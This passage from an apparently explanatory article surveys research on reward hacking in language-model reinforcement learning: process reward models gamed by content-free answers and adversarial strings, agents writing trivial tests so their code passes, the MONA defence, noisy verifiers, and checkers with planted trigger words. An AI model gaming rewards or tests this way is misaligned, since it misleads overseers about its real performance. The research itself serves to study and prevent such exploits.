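Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats, and it can never select a solution the model didn't write. Training on step scores can keep moving the policy towards whatever the process reward model overrates, while the policy's solutions become less like the ones annotators labelled. Uesato and colleagues did train on step scores, but only for five rounds. In each round, the policy built solutions by repeatedly choosing the best of 96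 possible next steps, then learned to imitate those solutions.

### When step scores became the reward

Rewarding steps is tempting because step scores can provide feedback even when every final answer is wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that, before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward from any of its attempts on 45.6% of MATH problems.

DeepSeek nevertheless used rule-based rewards for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek chose them because they resist reward hacking. Two experiments in their survey show what can happen when a process reward model supplies the reward instead.

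In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 competition problems, using the group-relative method. The only reward was the score that Skywork, a process reward model, gave the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

To find out what had raised the scores, the researchers had another model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy had barely risen.

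An earlier test by Tiwari and colleagues suggested that style hardly mattered, since rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores from a larger version of Skywork by only 0.02 on average. Training may have produced particular wordings that raised the reward model's scores but were rare in ordinary solutions, although the comparison is less certain because the two versions differ in size.

The policy trained with a second process reward model, from the Qwen family, reached a perfect score within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score given to any step in the answer, so every mathematical claim risked lowering it, and a sentence that made no claims avoided that risk.

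The researchers had attacked the reward models directly by searching for strings of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the average score Skywork gave these solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but it failed against the Qwen model. The attack could only add text to an existing solution, whereas training could also teach the policy to leave the solution out.

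In the second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained models on MATH problems with different rewards and tested them on GSM8K and on 500 held-out MATH problems. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checker | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of all step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Separate credit for each step | 67.7% | 34.0% |
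| Checker, with the product used only if every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Checker, with separate step credit used only if every attempt fails | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Gupta and Joshi's survey lists the first two GSM8K results as a fall from 71% to 31%, but the two figures come from separately trained models. Agrawal and colleagues do not report either model's accuracy before training, so the table can't show how much either one gained or lost.

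The third row uses the same process reward model as the second, also without a checker, but credits each step with its own score and those of later steps. Its far better result suggests that multiplying the scores caused much of the damage in the second row. When scores are multiplied, one badly judged step can distort the product and therefore the credit for every other step.

The difference almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, where the model scored 92.3% on GSM8K with the checker and 92.0% with the product. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger model's training changed only a small set of added parameters and allowed answers four times as long.

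### Approving a step before seeing its result

Step feedback creates another problem when an AI agent's early actions can affect how its later ones are scored. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Training can therefore reinforce a harmless-looking first step because it sets up a later exploit. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the credit for later rewards.

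Under MONA, training judges each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on an agent that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step's reward checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. An invented example shows the incentive:

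| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overseer's approval | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for code that passes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary total, without approval | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary total, with approval | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| MONA total for writing the tests | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Adding approval to ordinary training is not enough here, because the later reward still favors trivial tests. MONA leaves that reward out when training the agent to write tests, but still uses it when training the agent to write code. In the experiment, ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, so the code could pass by always returning that output. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the agent had not written.

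The overseer must decide whether to approve a step before seeing its results. If it approved tests because the later code passed them, trivial tests would again look best, and Farquhar and colleagues found that approval based on results can bring the exploit back. This requirement rules out some cheap ways of labelling steps, such as Math-Shepherd, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes as rating a step by whether sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. Approval can instead come from people, AI judges or even prediction markets, and the experiments suggest that fairly noisy forecasts can work well.

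Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA deliberately changes which strategy is best. The agent no longer learns a plan just because it works, so it can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance might well have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback was too great for the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They proposed MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

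MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits. Flattering the user can still earn immediate approval, and an agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA only avoids reinforcing multi-step exploits, so it doesn't remove a tendency to exploit rewards that a model may have learned elsewhere in its training.

### Where step feedback helps

The evidence for step scores is strongest when they are used to choose among finished solutions, and when the designer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers. In training, they are most useful where a final-answer checker provides no signal. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model only on 2,969 MATH problems that no attempt had solved after a first round of training. The model later solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems when the reward was the product of the step scores, compared with 49.4% when the reward came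 from the checker.

A process reward model is most open to exploitation when it replaces a reliable checker. Using it only when every attempt fails reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Agrawal and colleagues checked for exploitation by scoring solutions with a second process reward model that wasn't used in training. After training on the product alone, solutions averaged 0.51 on the original reward model but 0.03 on the second. With their method in the last row of the earlier table, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time in this test, so the restriction reduced exploitation but didn't produce more correct answers.

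Other methods aim to make the step judgements harder to fool. *LeanPRM* takes its training labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, though the resulting model still works on ordinary text and can make mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned step scores with programmed checks, such as whether a step returns the right type of result. These checks avoid a learned judge's biases, but a result of the right type can still be wrong.

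Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions scored poorly. A process reward model may therefore be least reliable on the problems where a policy most needs step feedback.

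## Automatic checkers that make mistakes

Reward models and step labels both depend on somebody's judgement. In 2024 and 2025, developers of reasoning models increasingly trained them on tasks that a program can mark. Mathematics problems need an answer key, and programming problems need unit tests, which check the code's output for particular inputs. The Tülu 3 training recipe gave this approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

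Automatic checks are cheap, need no annotators and seemed hard to cheat, but they can miss errors. A compiler doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do, and a set of tests covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. DeepSeek-R1 made automatic checks popular by combining rewards for correct final results with the group-relative advantage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, credit R1 with showing that this combination could produce a frontier-level model at relatively low cost. Despite the gaps in these checks, a review from the same period, cited by Gupta and Joshi, presents the approach as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

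### How often checkers are wrong

A checker that compares text will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Checkers that can do some algebra handle this case but still miss others. Plesner and colleagues give the example of an answer written as 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number.

In measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. Acceptance rates also varied with settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers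 given the same set of rewritten correct answers.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, about 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the fuller tests also made mistakes. Tests written by a language model can be too strict. In one study of software repair, 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the reference solution.

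Language models that act as judges lean towards accepting, though not always:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows come from MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. The last row comes from separate collections in which researchers created the wrong answers artificially.

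Nearly all of these rates are for a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

### What random errors do to the signal

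If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The policy can learn only from the difference, which is 0.7. With a perfect checker, it would be 1.

In general, a right answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

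J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. If the errors in the table above were random, J would be about 0.90 for the rule-based checker, 0.50 for the judge and 0.59 for the reward model. A coin toss would have a J of 0.

The group-relative method subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.1 that right and wrong answers have in common. It then divides by the standard deviation, σ, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J ÷ σ. In a large group where half of the answers are right, the gap is 2.0 with a perfect checker and 1.41 with the noisy one, or about 70% of the perfect checker's gap. That percentage drops to 56% when a tenth of the answers are right (1.86 instead of 3.33) and to 47% when nine-tenths are right. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on questions that the policy nearly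 always gets right or wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. If p is the share of wrong answers to a question and η is the learning rate, their simplest equation is

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears once because each update compares right answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. It appears a second time because the same adjustment to the model changes its probabilities most when they are near 50%. If the policy never produces a right answer, p is 1 and training doesn't change it, however good the checker is.

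The sign of J determines whether training improves the policy. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer as the policy learns. When J is zero, training pushes the policy in no particular direction, and its accuracy drifts randomly, depending on the samples. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and accuracy collapses. A checker with a false-positive rate of 60% and a false-negative rate of 50%, for example, has a J of −0.1.

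The equation predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise will slow learning without changing where it ends up, a pattern Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". A checker with a J of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

The prediction changes if training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so a weaker reward signal leaves it nearer the start. Suppose a policy begins with 50% accuracy, and the penalty is just strong enough that a perfect checker would take it to 82%. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the equation predicts that the policy would settle at about 75%, and that further training would not raise it to 82%.

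### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real unit tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They trained each model for two passes through the problems without a KL penalty and repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

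| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost almost all its ability when it was slightly negative. This is good evidence for the predicted boundary. It doesn't show that noisy training would eventually catch up, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy models still behind.

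At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for the late stages of training, but the formula favours the checker that makes only false positives, which did worse. In the formula, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t if there are some, where t is training time. The formula also describes a policy that is nearly always right, and these models solved only about one problem in six or seven.

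The early stages fit the result better. For a question that the model answers correctly 13% of the time, with eight answers per group as in the experiment, the expected advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.60 if they are all false positives. When a checker makes only false negatives, any answer it accepts is right and is usually the only one accepted in its group, so it gets a large advantage. The measured difference was 1.4 percentage points for one model at one value of J, so its size may not carry over to other settings.

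### Two studies with opposite titles

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much error is tolerable in training. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough". Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that claims of robustness to noise are invalid.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
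|---|---|---|
| Task | Short Python programs | Mathematics, then database queries |
| Training problems | 374 | 12,769 in the noisy mathematics set; 600 database queries |
| Main model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Source of error | Random reversal of the test results | Wrong answers in the answer key |
| When the error changes | Each time the problem comes up | Never |
| Error rates | 5% to 50% | 10% to 100% |
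| Length of training | About 260 steps | Three passes for mathematics, ten for queries |

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Every advantage then changes sign, so if two of eight answers are right, the advantage of each right answer goes from +1.73 to −1.73. If a group is reversed with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20% noise, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal on average for every question, because each visit to a question has an 80% chance of giving the right sign.

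The clean model earned an average validation reward of 0.890 over two late evaluations. Models came within 1 percentage point of this with noise of up to 20%, lost about 2 points at 30%, and did substantially worse at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, partly because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

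Reversing the results for each answer separately did more damage than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best reward was 0.864 with separate reversals, 0.891 with whole-group reversals, and 0.900 without noise. One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, so all the advantages are still zero. If each of eight wrong answers instead has a separate 10% chance of reversal, at least one is rewarded 57% of the time, and if only one is rewarded, it gets an advantage of +2.65. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each update less reliable. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs for some settings in this comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

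In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the checker makes the same errors every time the model attempts a mislabelled question. It rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model already tends to give because the incorrect answer keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match the bad key, the question has a false-negative rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 30% and a J of −0.3. A dataset with 10% bad labels may have a high J on average, but training on it still pushes the policy in the wrong direction on a tenth of the questions.

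Training only on incorrect labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500 compared with training on correct labels, and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on other competition problems. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels because its own mistakes were easy to reproduce. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. With several attempts per question, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

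The two papers' results are closer when error rates are similar. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.6 points, and Zhu and Kang measured 1.5. The losses of 8 to 10 points that Zhu and Kang emphasise come from data in which every label was wrong. Zhu and Kang also saw no further improvement after three passes, so the loss was not just due to slower learning. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random reversals do not model a checker that consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes.

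Real checkers make both kinds of error, but Zhu and Kang's design is closer to a faulty answer key. A deterministic program will also repeat its mistake whenever it sees the same answer. To test the effect of real labelling errors, they reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

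### Where the theory fails

J alone does not predict which models will learn despite noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the rewards reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed with 30% reversed. J was 0.2 in the Qwen run and 0.4 in the Llama run, so the equation predicted that noise would slow both models' learning, Qwen's more than Llama's.

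One possible reason is that the equation describes the average update, whereas real training estimates each update from a few answers. The checker's mistakes shrink the average signal in proportion to J but leave the random variation about as large. To make an update as reliable as with a perfect checker, a developer would need roughly 1/J² times as many answers, or about six times as many when J is 0.4. A model that is weak or inconsistent at the task may not recover from a run of bad updates.

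In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between model families when they gave some training questions wrong labels. A Llama model's results on new mathematics problems got worse once half or more of the labels were wrong. Its training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. A Qwen model showed the same weakness on graph puzzles, which probably appeared much less often in its earlier training.

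A checker's errors may also not be random. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was 0.75 or 0.35, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six sets of problems fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which judges that were right up to 81% of the time made the policy worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

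Answer keys filled with random numbers are harder to explain. The checker never accepts the right answer and almost never accepts a wrong one, so J is close to zero and the policy should drift. Zhu and Kang found that the policy collapsed instead, ending 6.7 to 27.8 percentage points below the untrained model. Accidental matches may be part of the cause. A single accepted answer in one of their groups of 16 would get an advantage of +3.87, so training would strongly reinforce the reasoning that led to it.

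The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), reversed rewards at random and saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They used a KL penalty but not the usual limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, and that the KL penalty could make some of the remaining loss permanent.

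### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, arithmetic can undo the average effect. Cai and colleagues do this by replacing each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an accepted answer now earns 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one earns −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or −0.14. A right answer then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong answer earns an average of 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

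The correction divides by J, so when J is small, the rewards become very large and training becomes unstable. The correction also has no effect if a developer applies it before computing the group-relative advantage, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values at a later stage.

Their other method needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight equal to that rate, 0.2 in the example, and a rejected answer a weight of 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. The average weight for a right answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0. For a wrong answer it is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, which is −0.7, or −J. On average, then, training directly lowers the probability of wrong answers only, and this makes right answers more probable.

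With random errors at those rates, both methods brought models close to the accuracy they reached with a perfect checker. They also helped when the error rate depended on format, raising the average score from 17.6% without correction to 31.2% and 31.9%. The method that needs only the false-negative rate was much less sensitive when the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong error rates.

The improvement was smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated its false-negative rate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that looks for wrongly rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

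| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rule-based checker, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

Correction added 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The choice of checker mattered far more, since training directly on the judge's verdicts gave worse results than training on the uncorrected rules for every model and left the Llama model below its starting point. Random error rates cannot explain this decline. A policy can also learn to trigger a judge's false positives, which later experiments examined.

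Plesner and colleagues found a similar contrast between two judges on Python problems, with one training run for each. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best reward of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, so that rate is little evidence of whether a judge is safe to train on.

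Corrections of this kind cannot compensate for a bad answer key. The formulas assume the same error rates for every question, but a mislabelled question has a negative J while correctly labelled questions have a J near 1. Zhu and Kang gave Cai's second method the true share of wrong labels, but when that share was 50%, the method did only about as well as ordinary training. They also tried four other improved training algorithms, including *DAPO*, and all five methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below ordinary training on correct labels. Checking and correcting the labels was the remedy that worked.

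### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. J is zero for random rewards, so the model should not have improved. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

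Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits the size of each update. Random rewards raise and lower each word's probability equally often, so the changes should cancel out. But the usual limit is a 20% rise, which a rare word can easily reach and a word with a probability of 90% cannot, because it would have to pass 100%. Clipping therefore holds back rare words more than common ones and strengthens whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and strengthening this useful habit would improve its answers. Models without the habit would gain nothing, which fits the results for Llama and OLMo2.

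Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have made it easier for the model to recall answers it had memorised. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 overstates what the Qwen model learned, but they don't show how random rewards would help it recall those answers.

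Other researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which counts against any explanation that relies entirely on Qwen's habits or training data. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

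Models probably also raise their scores by learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it, which doesn't require getting better at mathematics. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, rewarding models only for putting their answer in a box did at least as well as training on wrong labels. On MATH-500, both scored lower than training on correct labels, by about 9 points or less. In the experiment with random rewards, the gap from correct rewards was 7.7 points. The setups differ, but in both cases most of the measured improvement did not depend on the rewards being correct.

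If much of a Qwen model's gain on an old test comes without any correct signal, adding noise to the signal will seem to do little harm. This affects the evidence on noise because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Plesner and colleagues avoided mathematics partly for this reason, but their training on coding still included a small penalty for badly formatted answers, which the noise did not affect, so they could not fully separate gains in formatting from gains in programming.

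### Training on eight questions

A correct signal can also go a long way when there are very few questions. Rahman and colleagues trained models on just eight problems and measured the gains up to the point where the training reward levelled off:

| Model, trained on eight mathematics problems | Steps until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on a set of hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
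| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

At the same number of steps, models trained on 2,048 problems did no better on average on the mathematics tests than models trained on eight. The researchers kept only the problems that each model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, so every group of answers was likely to contain both successes and failures. Each step used 64 questions, so by step 302 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had produced about 2,400 groups of answers to each of the eight problems and received new feedback on its reasoning from every group.

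The gains extended beyond the subject of the training problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.0 points on MATH-500 after training on eight graph puzzles. Graph puzzles teach little of the mathematics in that test, so the training must mostly have made the model better at using, or at least presenting, what it already knew.

Llama models reached a perfect training reward sooner than Qwen models but generally needed at least 512 training problems to improve much on new ones. Rahman and colleagues checked whether each model's intermediate steps supported its final answer, and found that the Llama models often gave correct answers after reasoning that did not justify them, as would be expected if they had memorised eight answers. Yet their answers stayed more diverse than Qwen's throughout training.

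The researchers tested whether earlier training caused the difference by training a basic Llama model on more mathematical text, then on example solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then learned from eight problems, from noisy labels and from rewards with no answer key, though it had failed to learn from any of these before. Examples with only the final solutions to the same questions did not have this effect.

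## When training discovers an exploit

A policy cannot learn to cause random errors in the training signal, but it can learn to cause an exploitable one once training has reinforced a first lucky attempt. For this to happen, the signal must have a flaw, the policy must sometimes trigger it, and doing so must earn a higher reward than the policy's other attempts at the same question.

Suppose a policy tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. For a group of 64, it is 6.2%. Each training step covers many questions, so the probability per step is higher. With 16 groups of 16 rollouts per step, the exploit appears in about 23% of steps, or once every four or five. If the policy tried the exploit only once in a million attempts, it would appear about once every 3,900 steps, and most of the experiments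 described below ran for only a few hundred.

Training reinforces an exploit most strongly on questions that the policy cannot yet answer, because few other answers in the group earn a reward. In a group of 16 answers, an exploit gets a group-relative advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 fail, but only +0.88 if 8 of them are right.

Larger groups also reinforce an exploit more strongly on average. When one answer in a group of n uses the exploit and all the others fail, that answer has an advantage of √(n − 1), which is divided by n because the update averages over the group. A group contains an exploit with a probability of about n ÷ 1,000, so the average push toward the exploit is about √(n − 1) ÷ 1,000. Going from 16 rollouts to 64 roughly doubles it, from 0.0039 to 0.0079.

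### Capability thresholds

Whether a policy tries an exploit depends partly on what it is able to do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, using simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and insulin dosing, and an Atari game. As policy size increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour.

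In one traffic task, a policy controlled cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. To see why stopping scores well, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 60 miles per hour, and another car merging would bring the average for all 21 down to 54. If that car stops on the ramp instead, its passengers never arrive, but the average is 20 × 60 ÷ 21, or about 57.

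The larger policies in the pandemic task imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before many infections were visible. The larger policies were arguably better at managing the disease, and their behavior counts as hacking only because the designer also cared about politics.

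Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. The true reward fell when they let cars choose more precise accelerations, and fell slightly when they gave the pandemic policy more test results. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But with four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not decline as policies got larger. For example, a game-playing policy rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points as it got larger, although some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level.

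These networks learned from scratch and were far smaller than language models, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed don't show where a language model's behaviour might change. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and saw no such shift. Still, a designer who tested only the smaller traffic policies would have seen them merge properly at every size and had little reason to expect the larger ones to stop doing so.

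### Trigger words planted in a checker

Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker that was otherwise exact. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always measure true accuracy as well as the reward. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on new problems:

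| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" did very different amounts of damage because the two words changed the rest of the answer in different ways. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly worked through the sum as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned the reward, there was little difference in reward left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. Models rewarded for "python" began writing code that nothing would run and making up its output.

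The researchers measured this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They took the answers from before training that contained the trigger, calculated each one's group-relative advantage using the true reward, and averaged the results. Suppose 20% of all answers are right, which makes the standard deviation of the reward 0.4. If 30% of the answers containing some phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is roughly (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4, or +0.25. If only 10% are right, it is about −0.25.

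They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. Four of them show how the outcome depended on both the conditional advantage and how common the phrase was at the start:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
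| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases were about equally correlated with wrong answers, but one was twice as common as the other. The model rewarded for the more common phrase ended up repeating the question's instructions without solving anything. When the rarer phrase was rewarded, it disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems, and it did almost no harm. Phrases correlated with right answers became more frequent as right answers did, even if the phrases were rare at first, and they then kept accuracy below what training with a correct checker would have produced.

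According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the product doesn't rank these four cases by damage. The product is about −0.017 for the phrase that caused a collapse and −0.008 for the harmless one, but positive for the two that did moderate damage. The sign also determines whether a common trigger stalls learning or reverses it.

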